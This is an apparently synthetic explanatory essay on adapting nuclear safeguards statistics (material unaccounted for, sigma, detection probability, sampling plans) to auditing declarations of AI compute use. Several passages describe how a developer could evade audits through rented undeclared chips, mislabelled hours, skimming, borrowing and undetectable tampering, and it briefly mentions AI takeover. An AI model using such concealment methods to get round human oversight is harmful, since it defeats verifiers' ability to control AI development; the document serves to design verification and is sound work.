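# Tolerated discrepancy and detection probability in AI compute accounting

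## Compute declarations and the safeguards idea behind them

In a compute declaration, an AI company or a state reports the AI chips it holds and how it divided their running time among uses. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, which allows chips of different makes to be counted together. An H100 running for an hour provides one H100e-hour. A verifier compares the declaration with what an outsider can measure, and the two never agree exactly. The verifier therefore has to decide how large a gap to tolerate, how reliably and how quickly to detect a larger one, and how often to accept wrongly suspecting an honest company. Inspectors of nuclear material have faced the same decisions for half a century, and people who work on AI verification often borrow from them.

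A hypothetical developer has the equivalent of one million H100s, which provide 336 million H100e-hours over two weeks. It declares that it used them in the proportions of a sample disclosure from Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026): 64% for research that makes models more capable, 19% for serving customers, 4% for classifiers that watch for misuse, 4% for other research, 2% for customer traffic that the company later trained on, and 7% idle. An auditor adds up the job logs and idle-time records and finds evidence for only 326 million hours. The missing 10 million hours are about 3% of the total, equivalent to about 30,000 H100s running continuously for the two weeks. Some jobs may have crashed before the logging software recorded them, or a team may have run experiments off the books, but the auditor can't tell which from the total alone.

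Real figures of this kind have begun to appear, though they are harder to check. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, includes compute allocation among three public measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work took about 6% of the company's AI research compute from 13 to 20 July, and AI-led research took about 12%. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, which Downing (2026) covers in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, breaks down an $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of the year. Most went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. Nobody can check the two sets of figures against each other, because the July figures are shares of research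 compute over about a week, the filing is in dollars over six months, and a dollar does not necessarily buy the same number of chip-hours under every contract.

### Why limit research compute, and who would check

Most of the demand for compute declarations comes from concern about how fast AI could progress. AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors, and if that part keeps growing, progress could accelerate itself, a process often called an intelligence explosion. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues for "pacing", meaning any intervention that delays when AI systems reach a given level of capability. The preferred intervention is a cap on capabilities research compute, which is the computing power used to make AI systems more capable, including experiments, training and the internal use of models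 for that work.

Lifland argues that if only the big training runs were delayed, researchers would keep finding better algorithms in the meantime. The unused improvements would accumulate, and could cause a sudden jump in capabilities once someone approved the next run, or leak to a rival before then. A cap on all research compute also slows the discovery of better algorithms.

Larsen and Dean add an argument for declarations that doesn't depend on choosing a cap. Any measure that slows AI development must either reduce an input, such as compute or labour, or impose a safeguard that makes the inputs less productive. Either way, a company could follow the rule on the chips that people watch and ignore it on the rest, so someone has to account for all the chips. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they consider probably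 too little to prevent a takeover by AI. This is a guess by advocates of a slowdown (they and Lifland all publish through the AI Futures Project), but the argument for keeping accounts doesn't depend on it. The level of the cap does matter for tolerance. In the invented case, the missing 3% would add less than a twentieth to the declared research compute, whereas under a 15% cap the same hours would add a fifth.

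Panda (2026) points out in *Trust, but P(verify)* that writers on AI tend to conflate two forms of nuclear verification, which differ in who does the checking. In one, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) looks inside a state to establish that its civilian nuclear programme is civilian. In the other, used in arms control, the parties to an agreement check on each other.

For compute, an auditor does the inside check. Lifland has independent auditors in mind, ideally with government support, and Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk-assessment teams. These people can ask for a missing log and perhaps have it within a day. A rival state can't count on that, and it must allow for the host government helping with concealment. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) address this harder case in *Verifying International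 Agreements on AI*. They look for methods that would hold up against a state determined to cheat, without exposing anyone's models, data or code, and they consider only uses of thousands of chips over several months.

### Three ways to file a false declaration

A declaration can be false because the inventory omits chips, the log omits chip-hours, or the log records chip-hours under the wrong use.

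Missing chips could supply a covert project, meaning AI research on chips or at sites that appear in no declaration. A developer might only need to rent the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the compute that developers use from the compute they own, because some of them mostly rent from cloud companies. An auditor who built the inventory from purchase records would miss a rented cluster. If the invented developer left 30,000 rented H100s off its list, the accounts for the million chips it did list could still balance exactly.

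With missing chip-hours, by contrast, the auditor knows about the chips, but the log has no entry for some of their running time. The logged total is therefore less than the chips could have delivered, which is the gap of ten million hours in the example.

The totals still balance if a company mislabels hours, for example by entering an experiment on a better training method as safety research or recording a busy rack as idle. The company need not be lying, since two honest people could label the same job differently. Larsen and Dean count anything that makes models more capable as capabilities work, even if it also makes them safer, but they concede that they have no crisp definition and that there are many edge cases.

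Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's work in much the same way: confirm that declared uses are what the operator claims, confirm that known data centres have accounted for all their use, and confirm that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Lifland distinguishes only between compute that auditors can see into and compute that they cannot, which groups missing chips with missing hours. The finer division is more useful for setting a tolerance, since only missing hours show up directly as a shortfall in the totals. An auditor could insist that the totals match perfectly and still overlook a rented cluster and a mislabelled experiment. Mislabelled hours add to the shortfall only if someone tests what the jobs did, for instance by replay, which means re-running a random sample of recorded computations to check them against the operator's declaration.

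Undeclared research compute is capabilities research compute that a company or state leaves out of its declaration or declares as another use. The term covers all three routes.

### The vocabulary of nuclear safeguards

The IAEA's safeguards are the technical checks it uses to verify that states keep their promises about nuclear material. INFCIRC/153, which details those promises for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, gives the objective as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", as quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. That wording does not promise certainty, and the IAEA (2022) rules out absolute assurance in its *Safeguards Glossary*, referring instead to credible assurance and deterrence through the risk of early detection.

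For a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, diversion covers removing material from peaceful activities for weapons or "for purposes unknown", so inspectors need not prove what the material was for. Under a compute rule in the same form, the auditor would not have to prove what the missing compute hours were used for.

The table gives the other terms, with the meaning that each takes on for compute.

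| Term | For nuclear material | For compute |
|---|---|---|
| Significant quantity | Roughly the material for one bomb, including what is lost in making it | The amount of undeclared research compute that the regime aims to catch |
| Material unaccounted for (MUF) | Book inventory minus measured inventory at the end of a period | Unaccounted compute: available chip-hours minus all chip-hours shown to have gone to declared uses or to have stood idle |
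| Measurement error (sigma) | Standard deviation of MUF that comes from measurement alone | Standard deviation of unaccounted compute when every declaration is true |
| Timeliness goal | Longest time that may pass between a diversion and its detection | Longest time that may pass between the undeclared use and its detection |
| Detection probability | Chance of identifying a diversion of a stated size | Chance that undeclared use of a stated size raises an alarm within the timeliness goal |
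| False-alarm rate | Chance that a check points to missing material when nobody diverted any | Chance that a check raises an alarm when every declaration is true |

MUF is the centre of the method. The IAEA's formula is

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

where PB is the measured stock at the start of the period, X everything that came in, Y everything that went out and PE the measured stock at the end. Suppose a plant starts with 500 kg, takes in 200 kg and ships 180 kg. Its books then show 520 kg. If the scales show 517 kg, MUF is 3 kg. The compute version is a shorter sum: in the running example, 336 million available hours minus 326 million hours with evidence behind them leaves 10 million.

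Whether 3 kg is alarming depends on what the plant handles. The IAEA expects a MUF of exactly zero when the material comes as countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, and investigates anything else. Some discrepancy is normal when the material comes in bulk, as powder or solution, and MUF can even be negative. Compute accounts include both chips, which are items, so every missing one needs an explanation, and chip-hours, which are more like bulk material, so some discrepancy is normal.

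Measurement uncertainty makes possible a concealment method that the IAEA calls diversion into MUF (material unaccounted for). The diverter takes some material without falsifying the records and expects the shortfall to be mistaken for measurement error. This works best when sigma, the standard deviation of that error, is large. The equivalent in compute accounting would be an unlogged research job small enough to pass for one of the usual crashed runs. The tolerated discrepancy is the largest gap between declared and measured compute that triggers no further action. Raising it spares honest operators some inspection visits but lets dishonest ones hide more compute.

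Two of the nuclear terms rest on physical facts that have no obvious equivalent for compute. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of building a bomb "cannot be excluded". Timeliness refers to the time a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal components of a weapon. For compute, one would have to know how many chip-hours would produce a dangerous advance in AI research, and how quickly they could do so.

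A false-alarm rate means little without a unit such as "per check", "per site" or "per year", because a small chance per check can add up to many false alarms a year for an auditor with many sites.

### Where chip-hours differ from plutonium

Plutonium is a stock, so an inspector who distrusts a measurement can usually weigh the material again. Repeating a measurement averages out random errors, though not a consistent bias such as a scale that always reads high. Chip-hours are a flow, so an auditor can't measure them again once they have been used. The auditor can recount the chips at any time, but the count doesn't show what the chips did last week. Establishing that requires records made at the time, such as job logs, power readings and network traffic records. If nobody kept them, a later inspection can't replace them. Replay recovers part of the advantage of a stock because a computation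 can be run again, but it only works for computations that somebody recorded.

Late detection is also less useful for compute because compute is a flow. Inspectors who discover a plutonium diversion late may still find the plutonium, but chip-hours can't be recovered once used, and the research result or trained model they produced can be copied.

The other difference is that the same chip can do both permitted work and work that a cap would limit. It can serve customers at noon and run training experiments at one o'clock without anyone moving it. The closest counterpart in nuclear safeguards is what the IAEA calls misuse, rather than diversion of material. Misuse is undeclared production at a declared facility, as when an operator puts uranium targets into a safeguarded reactor to make plutonium. But those targets are physical objects that have to enter and leave the reactor, whereas changing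 a chip's workload only requires changing the software. Even a precise count of chips and hours therefore doesn't show how much of the counted time went to the limited work.

### The present legal position

US federal arrangements on frontier AI are voluntary, and their terms, as reported up to 6 December 2026, include no numerical tolerance for compute declarations. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes the executive order of 2 June as setting up an optional review before release, which covers advanced models rather than chip-hours. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) likewise describes the administration as relying on developers' cooperation instead of mandatory safety requirements.

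The newest commitments come closer to an audit. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December. They also promised internal safety teams and a roadmap for technical controls by the same date, followed in January by minimum standards for those controls and a board review. None of these commitments mentions compute or sets a deadline for the auditors to finish. Discussion between states is still about agreements that governments might one day want to verify, and Baker and colleagues frame their own discussion the same way.

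A company that wanted to declare its compute anyway would have to choose where to do so. Dean and Larsen (2026), in the full version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest starting with the safety framework that developers publish under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and moving as soon as possible to a channel that carries real liability, such as financial disclosures. They also suggest that the company publish an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. Publishing these would not set a limit beyond which anyone has to act.

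## How a discrepancy is turned into an alarm

The nuclear balance behind material unaccounted for (MUF) begins and ends with a measured stock. Nobody can store chip-hours, so the compute version starts from the hours the chips could have run:

unaccounted compute = available chip-hours − verified uses − verified idle time

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 H100e for a 30-day month. Each could run for 720 hours, for a total of 720 million H100e-hours. If the auditor can verify 650 million hours of declared uses and 50 million hours of idle time, 20 million hours (2.8% of the total) are unaccounted for. The auditor uses the rest of the method to decide whether 20 million hours is a large discrepancy.

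The auditor needs to check idle time as much as use. Otherwise, the developer could eliminate the gap by reporting 70 million idle hours instead of 50 million. Nuclear accounts have the same weakness. The IAEA calls entries such as waste and discards "MUF tuners" because an operator can use them to set MUF to any value if nobody checks them. A developer could use compute account entries for crashed jobs, maintenance and broken chips in the same way.

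### How large an honest gap can be

A verifier can estimate sigma, the typical size of an honest gap, by combining the errors in the terms of the balance. If those errors are independent, their squares add up. Suppose an honest developer used 670 million hours and left 50 million idle, and the auditor's figures are typically off by 0.5% for available hours, 3% for uses and 10% for idle time (all invented numbers). The errors are then 3.6 million, 20.1 million and 5 million hours, and

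σ = √(3.6² + 20.1² + 5²) ≈ 21 million hours

which is about 3% of the total. Nearly all of it comes from the figure for uses. Perfect knowledge of the chips and the idle time would only reduce sigma to 20 million hours, whereas halving the error on uses would reduce it to about 12 million. An auditor in this position should spend money on better usage logs before paying for a better chip count.

Some errors cancel because they affect both of the quantities being compared. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, the documentation for a nuclear accounting program, gives a formula for sigma that subtracts a term for the error shared by the opening and closing inventories, since an instrument that reads high at the start of the period also reads high at the end. An error in the rate for converting other chips into H100e could cancel in the same way. If the rate is 5% too high, it inflates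 both the available hours and the used hours, and a gap of 20 million hours grows only to 21 million. But if the auditor gets the available hours from a chip inventory and the used hours from power readings, a 5% error in one of them does not cancel, and it can create or hide a gap of more than 30 million hours.

The IAEA has standard values for the expected error in closing a balance at nuclear plants, based on operating experience from the 1970s. They are 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel, 1% for plutonium reprocessing and 25% for a waste store. The calculations that follow use errors of 3% and 1% for compute as illustrations, not as estimates of how accurately anyone could count it in practice.

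Three things could make sigma misleading for compute even if the arithmetic is right:

- **Mistakes.** A statistical manual from the IAEA (1982) separates measurement errors, where an instrument gives the wrong value, from mistakes, where someone records or reports the wrong one. Its methods assume that the data contain no mistakes. Much of an honest compute gap could consist of them, for example when the logging software misses a job. A sigma that reflects only the precision of the instruments would be too small.
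- **Large jobs.** Burr, Krieger and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards*, expect nuclear balances to follow a roughly normal curve because each one combines many measurements. One AI training job could dominate a month's account. If it occupied 100,000 H100e for two weeks, losing its log would open a gap of 34 million hours, or 4.7%. With a sigma of 1%, a normal curve says this practically never happens, but losing a log is an ordinary accident.
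- **Losses in one direction.** Measurement errors can go either way, whereas a crashed job only ever removes hours from the log. An honest developer's gap would therefore average somewhat more than zero. The verifier has to subtract the normal loss before testing, and the developer has a reason to exaggerate it.

### From sigma to a threshold

The verifier chooses a false-alarm rate α per check and sets the threshold at

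T = z(1−α) × σ

where z(1−α) is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed error stays below with probability 1−α. For a 5% false-alarm rate it is 1.645. With a 3% error, sigma is 21.6 million hours and the threshold is 35.5 million, or 4.9% of the month's total. With a 1% error the threshold is 11.8 million hours, or 1.6%. The developer with 20 million missing hours would pass the first test and fail the second, although its accounts are the same in both cases.

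If the verifier relies on statistics alone, T is the tolerated discrepancy. It is tempting to read it as the most that a cheat can get away with, but the measurement error also affects a cheat's accounts. When someone diverts M hours, the unaccounted compute still varies with standard deviation σ, only now around M instead of zero. The chance that it exceeds the threshold is

detection probability = Φ(M/σ − z(1−α))

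where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. A diversion exactly as large as the threshold gives Φ(0), or 50%. The developer would have even odds of escaping with 4.9% of its compute, because half the time the measurement error would hide part of the diversion. It might also get away with more.

To find the diversion that the test catches with a chosen probability 1−β, set the detection probability equal to 1−β. Then M/σ − z(1−α) must equal z(1−β), so

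M = (z(1−α) + z(1−β)) × σ

For a 90% detection probability, z(1−β) is 1.282. Adding the 1.645 for a 5% false alarm rate gives about 2.93, so the test detects diversions of 2.93 sigma or more with at least 90% probability. With a 3% error, 2.93 sigma is 63 million hours, which is about 8.8% of the month's total, or 88,000 H100e running all month. With a 1% error, it is 21 million hours, about 2.9% of the total, or 29,000 H100e.

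Whether 88,000 is small depends on what the rule allows. A 15% cap on capabilities research would allow this developer 150,000 H100e, so it could exceed the cap by more than half before the chance of detection reached 90%.

The 90% and 5% come from nuclear practice. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA gives 90% as its "high" level of detection probability and 20% as its "low" level, and says it usually sets the false-alarm rate at 5% or less. Its current glossary adds a middle level of 50%, gives 1% as an example of a false-alarm rate, and describes thresholds of two or three sigma as typical. The table shows what these choices would mean for the developer's month.

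| False-alarm rate per check | Detection probability | Diversion caught, in sigmas | With a 3% error | With a 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 0.80 | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 50% | 1.64 | 4.9% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 90% | 2.93 | 8.8% | 2.9% |
| 5% | 95% | 3.29 | 9.9% | 3.3% |
| 1% | 90% | 3.61 | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| 0.13% (threshold at three sigma) | 90% | 4.28 | 12.8% | 4.3% |

Burr and colleagues use the value in the fourth row, rounded to 3.3. To detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, one significant quantity, with 95% probability and a 5% false alarm rate, they need a sigma of 8/3.3, or about 2.4 kg.

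The table also shows that the detectable diversion depends far more on measurement error than on the choice of probabilities. Cutting the measurement error from 3% to 1% shrinks the detectable diversion by two-thirds, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% raises it by less than a quarter. The false-alarm rate matters more to a verifier who runs the test at many sites or many times a year.

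All these probabilities assume that the verifier knows sigma, but in practice the verifier estimates it from past inspections. Burr and colleagues simulated how good such estimates are when the inspector has only a few earlier pairs of measurements, each made by the operator and the inspector on the same item. Estimates from four pairs were probably too uncertain to use, while estimates from fifty pairs, collected over five inspections, were considerably better. A new compute regime would start with no pairs. If the verifier believed sigma was 3% when it was really 4%, the false-alarm rate would be 11% instead of the nominal 5%, and the chance of catching an 8.8% diversion would be 83% instead of 90%.

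### Errors that average out and errors that persist

A longer accounting period helps only against some errors. Suppose first that each month's 3% error is independent of the others, so overestimates in some months partly offset underestimates in others. Over twelve months, the available hours grow twelvefold, to 8.64 billion, but sigma grows only by the square root of twelve, to 75 million hours. Sigma therefore falls from 3% of the total to 0.87%. The smallest diversion that can be detected with 90% probability at a 5% false-alarm rate falls to about 2.5% of the year's compute, or 25,000 H100e running all year.

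Now suppose the 3% is a constant bias, such as one from a badly calibrated power meter. The bias is the same every month, but the verifier doesn't know its size or direction. The twelve monthly errors then add up without cancelling, so sigma for the year is 259 million hours and the detectable share stays at 8.8% despite the extra data.

Real accounts would contain both kinds of error. If half of the variance in the monthly figure comes from independent errors and half from a constant bias, the detectable share for the year is about 6.5%, which is closer to the result for constant bias alone than to the result for independent errors alone. To set a tolerance, the verifier therefore needs to know both how accurate the account is (to within 3%, for example) and how much of the error persists from month to month.

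Bias can also give the developer an advantage. Suppose the auditor's instruments make the unaccounted compute look 3% smaller than it is, and the developer knows this while the auditor doesn't. The developer could take 21.6 million hours every month with an average gap of zero.

The usual remedy for bias is calibration. Nuclear laboratories measure a standard of known contents and correct for the difference. An auditor of compute could run a job of known size on known chips and check how many hours the developer's system records. This would expose a faulty meter or a logging program that always rounds down. It would be less effective against biases that affect only certain jobs, since the test job might not be one of them. The IAEA also allows for a "residual bias" that remains after any correction.

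The detectable discrepancy is a smaller percentage of a year's account than of a month's, even though it is more hours. With independent errors, it is 2.5% for a year, or 219 million hours, and 8.8% for a single month, or 63 million hours. The year's account is better suited to detecting a steady leak of research compute. But if the concern is one intense project that needs 100 million hours in March, the account for March is the better test, and it gives an answer sooner.

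According to Sandia National Laboratories, the statisticians Avenhaus and Jaech showed in the 1980s that closing the books monthly and combining the twelve results doesn't improve the chance of detecting a loss spread over the whole period in an unknown pattern. For a fixed false-alarm rate, the best test adds up the balances and ignores the dates in between. Dividing a plant into smaller areas doesn't help either. In the example, twelve separate monthly tests that together produced one false alarm in twenty years would detect the steady 2.5% diversion only a little over a third of the time, against 90% for the annual total. Monthly accounts do show roughly when and where a loss occurred, and they are better at detecting sudden losses.

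### Checking a sample of items

A balance test can't find mislabelled hours, such as 63 million hours of research entered as customer traffic. The IAEA calls the nuclear equivalent "diversion into D", where D is the difference between the operator's figures and the inspector's. The records are false, so the inspector can detect the diversion only by measuring the containers and comparing the results with the operator's declarations.

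Inspectors can't measure everything, so they take a random sample. Suppose that d of N items violate the rules, and that the inspector wants to find at least one of them with probability 1−β. The IAEA's formula for the number to inspect is

n ≈ N × (1 − β^(1/d))

If the inspector examines a fraction f of the items, each violating item has a chance of about 1−f of being missed, so the chance of missing all d of them is about (1−f)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for f gives the formula. For a nuclear store, d is the significant quantity divided by the amount in each container, rounded up, because that is the smallest number of containers a diverter would have to empty.

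The required sample size depends heavily on d, the number of violating chips. With a million chips and 90% detection, the inspector would have to examine 900,000 to find a single violating chip. If there are 100 violating chips, about 22,800 examinations are enough. If there are 10,000, the inspector needs 231, and if there are 88,000, the size of diversion that the monthly balance detects at 90/5, the inspector needs 27. The formula is an approximation, and *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, by Krieger and Burr, examines its accuracy. In the last case, the exact number is 25, two fewer than the formula gives.

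A sample of 27 sounds like a bargain next to a full account of 720 million hours, but the two tests look for different things. The sample works only if examining a violating chip shows that something is wrong with it, and checking serial numbers can't do that for a misused chip. (Replay, which samples recorded computations instead of chips, is one answer, with difficulties of its own.)

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) used the same logic to estimate the cost of inspecting the world's AI chips. In the proposed scheme, the chips would have built-in features that help verify how their owners use them. Inspectors would choose serial numbers at random, and the operator would have to produce those chips. The inspectors would then check that each chip is in its declared location and that nobody has tampered with it.

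Baker assumed that a serious violation would take between 10,000 and 100,000 chips for a year, and that they would be hidden among 2.5 billion, far more than the industry was making at the time. The formula, a variant of one by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, treats each examination as an independent draw:

chips examined per year = F × log(1−p) / log(1−M/N)

Here p is the detection probability, M the number of violating chips, N the total number of chips and F the number of inspection rounds a year. With p at 90%, one round a year and 10,000 violating chips, the number of examinations is log(0.1) / log(1 − 0.000004), or about 580,000. With 100,000 violating chips, it is about 58,000. The IAEA formula gives nearly the same results.

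A violator in a hurry could use 120,000 chips for a month instead of 10,000 for a year. Inspectors would have to come every month, but they would need to examine only a twelfth as many chips each time, so the number examined per year would stay the same. If the number of chips in the world doubled and the violation stayed the same size, the number of examinations would double.

Baker puts the IAEA's workload at 25,000 seals and roughly 140,000 other items a year. The upper figure for chips is between three and four times the IAEA's total, and the lower figure is well below it. Baker describes these as back-of-the-envelope calculations, but they suggest that the number of chips is not the main obstacle to inspecting them.

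### When the cheat chooses where to hide

Baker's formula assumes that inspectors draw chips independently and at random from all existing chips. Someone trying to evade inspection would try to make that assumption false.

The obvious way to evade sampling is to keep the chips off the list. A chip with no declared serial number can't be selected, so if all 10,000 violating chips are in an undeclared building, sampling the list has zero probability of finding them, however many chips the inspectors examine. To find such chips, Baker's proposal relies instead on satellite images, human sources, inspections of suspicious sites, and monitoring of chip factories and purchases. No formula gives the detection probabilities of these methods, and estimating them is most of the difficulty.

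Even if every chip is on the list, the probability of detection is limited by the share of data centres that inspectors visit. Suppose there are 500 large data centres, the violator has put all 10,000 chips in one of them, and inspectors visit 50 centres a year at random. The probability of detection in a year can't exceed 10%, however many chips they examine at each centre. To reach 90%, they would have to visit at least 450. This may be feasible, since the IAEA figures in Baker include about 2,900 field inspections a year, but the number of chips examined doesn't show whether it is. Inspectors who can't visit every centre must also keep their schedule unpredictable, or the violator will use centres that are not on it.

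Operators can also move chips between sites. Nuclear inspectors worry about "borrowing", in which a state covers a shortage at one plant with material from another until the inspectors leave. The IAEA responds by inspecting several plants simultaneously or making random visits at short notice. Baker suggests similar measures for chips, including short-notice visits and inspectors at the exits who check whatever leaves a room. These should work reasonably well for hardware, which is heavy and connected by cables, but they would not catch a prohibited job that the operator stops when the inspectors arrive.

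The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every violating chip they examine. If the examination catches only half of them and its failures are independent, doubling the sample roughly compensates. But failures are unlikely to be independent when one engineer has designed the method of concealment. If the violator finds a way to tamper with a chip that the examination can't detect, it will use it on all 10,000, and the inspectors will miss every one. A larger sample doesn't correct this error, which is the sampling equivalent of a constant bias.

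Finally, the cheat can choose how thinly to spread the violation. A diverter of nuclear material can empty a few containers or skim a little from many. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) reports that IAEA experts therefore calculate detection probabilities for a range of cases between the two. A developer that wants the equivalent of 30,000 H100e could use 30,000 chips full-time, or take 3% of the time on each of a million chips. In the first case, 77 random examinations would find at least one misused chip with 90% probability, if the misuse is visible. In the second, every chip is in violation, but only slightly. If the inspector can measure a single chip's hours to within 5% and flags only differences of more than three times that, the test will flag fewer than one chip in a hundred.

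Skimming has a weakness of its own, because the small differences all point the same way. The inspector can average them. Burr and colleagues describe the IAEA as using both tests, one on each item and one on the overall difference between operator and inspector. For N items of which the inspector measures n, the variance of the estimated overall difference D in the simplest case is

σ_D² = N² × (σ_R²/n + σ_S²)

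where σ_R is the random error per item and σ_S the systematic error that all the items share. With 1,000 chips and a random error of 5% each, the average is accurate to about 0.16%, and a 3% shortfall stands out clearly. But n divides only the random part. If the measurements also share a systematic error of 2%, the 3% shortfall is only one and a half standard deviations, and examining a million chips wouldn't change that.

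Safeguards statisticians have tried to make the detection probability independent of how a diverter distributes the falsification. Sanborn (1981), in *Some Sample-Size Considerations in Material Accountancy Verification*, discusses sample sizes for which that probability depends only on the total amount falsified. This is the right property to ask for, because the inspector doesn't have to guess the diverter's strategy. The standard calculations still simplify, for instance by assuming that a diverter takes the same amount from each falsified item. When *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions Via Stochastic Simulation* tested that assumption, the results for partly emptied items were considerably more complicated than the simple model implies. Partial diversion is easy with chips, since an operator can divide a chip's time in any proportion by changing a schedule.

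## The case for fixed goals modelled on nuclear safeguards

The formulas can be used only after someone has chosen a quantity worth detecting, a deadline and two error rates. One view of compute verification, modelled on the IAEA's numerical goals for nuclear material, is that the parties should choose these values before the first declaration and then keep them fixed.

Without a stated detection goal, the parties can't judge whether the logs are accurate enough. Suppose they want to be able to catch a developer with a million H100e if it runs undeclared research on 50,000 of them (an arbitrary figure) for a month, which comes to 36 million H100e-hours. They ask for a 90% chance of detection when the auditor closes the month's account, and they accept a 5% chance per month of a false alarm. To meet both targets, the diversion must be at least 2.93 times sigma, the standard deviation of the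 accounting error. Sigma can therefore be at most 12.3 million hours, or 1.7% of the developer's total. If sigma is 3% of the total, the chance of detection is only about 51%. The parties would learn this before the regime starts, and could then pay for better logs, accept a goal of detecting only larger diversions, or look for other evidence.

Setting the numbers in advance also makes favouritism harder. An auditor who sets the tolerance after seeing the gap can find a reason to excuse one company or pursue another, and a rival state will suspect this even when it isn't happening. IAEA inspectors choose the false-alarm probability before they run their tests. The agency's 2001 glossary also defines when a gap becomes serious. A discrepancy of one significant quantity or more counts as a possible anomaly, as does turning inspectors away or tampering with a seal.

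Fixed numbers also let outsiders judge whether inspectors have fallen short, which they couldn't do if the agency promised only to be vigilant. The IAEA sets a two-part goal for each plant. For the quantity part, inspectors must be able to conclude that nobody diverted a significant quantity over the accounting period, including by taking a little at a time. For the timeliness part, they must be able to conclude that nobody took that much abruptly during the year. The IAEA counts the goal as fully attained if inspectors have met all the criteria for the plant and resolved every anomaly of at least one significant quantity in good time. However, this measures only the inspectors' work at plants they know about.

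### Where the nuclear numbers come from

The treaty documents use the terms "significant quantities" and "timely detection" without defining either. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* recounts that the IAEA left the definitions to an advisory group of technical experts, who worked on them for several years and submitted numbers in 1977. The table gives the main values for quantity and time from the IAEA's glossaries. Highly enriched uranium is at least 20% uranium-235, and the uranium quantities include only that isotope.

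| Material | Significant quantity | Time to turn it into weapon components | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as oxide or another unirradiated compound | Same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in fuel that has been in a reactor | Same | 1–3 months | Three months |
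| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The 8 kg figure is an estimate of the plutonium needed to make one nuclear device. *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* (Cochran and Paine, 1995) traces it to a 1967 United Nations document that the IAEA cites. The estimate applies to a country's first bomb and includes material unavoidably lost in manufacturing. The Nagasaki bomb contained 6.1 kg of plutonium, so 8 kg would leave nearly a quarter for losses.

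The time limits come from the third column. To estimate conversion times, the IAEA assumes that the state has already built the facilities it needs, tested its processes on dummy components, and made and tested every non-nuclear part of the weapon. The estimates therefore cover only the time needed to turn the diverted material into finished metal parts. The estimate for metal fits the historical record. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards* (Thomas Cochran, 2005) calculates from shipping dates that Los Alamos made the last uranium components of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less.

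Detection probabilities and false-alarm rates have no such physical basis. The IAEA's high, medium and low detection probabilities (90%, 50% and 20%) are levels of effort, and its 5% ceiling on false alarms exists to limit how many discrepancies inspectors must investigate. Even the 90% is nominal, because it describes how many items inspectors sample. The IAEA notes that the actual probability can be lower if inspectors' instruments fail to recognise a falsified item.

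Cochran finds the one-month goal puzzling because it is three or four times the IAEA's own estimate of how long a state would need to turn plutonium metal into weapon components. If a state took the metal the day after a monthly inspection, inspectors would discover the loss about three weeks after the components were ready. Cochran also thinks a month is too short for diplomacy, because the state would finish its components before the IAEA's staff could write their report and its board could bring the matter to the Security Council. Actual inspections are less frequent than the goals imply, because the IAEA is short of money and member states resist more frequent visits.

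The gap is somewhat smaller than it looks. The conversion times leave out transport and the final assembly of the weapon, and few states would have everything else ready. Early detection is also supposed to deter cheating, which it can do even if nobody could stop the bomb in time. But Cochran's complaint applies to any regime that bases its deadline only on how quickly a cheat could finish. A compute regime would also need to estimate how long the other parties take to respond, and set its detection deadline early enough to leave them that time.

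### The dispute over 8 kilograms

The advisory group called its values provisional guidelines, not requirements. Nearly fifty years later, the IAEA still uses the group's figures of 8 kg and 25 kg, despite more than thirty years of criticism.

Cochran and Paine, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, wanted the IAEA to cut the figures about eightfold, to 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235. They estimated that the Nagasaki design with only 3 kg of plutonium would still have exploded with the force of about a thousand tons of TNT. The IAEA had acknowledged that smaller amounts could suffice, but regarded these as special cases that required the sophisticated techniques of established nuclear powers. Cochran and Paine replied that American designers had those techniques by the early 1950s. In 1951 the United States tested devices with as little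 as 1 to 2 kg of plutonium, and much of the design information has since become public.

They also objected to the allowance for manufacturing losses, because bomb-makers could recover much of the lost material and because a state can take material from several plants. They reasoned that the figure for each plant should be well below the minimum for a bomb. More recently, Woo, Ryu and Lee (2021) revisited the question in *Reconsideration of Significant Quantity (SQ) for Pu*, with low-yield battlefield weapons in mind.

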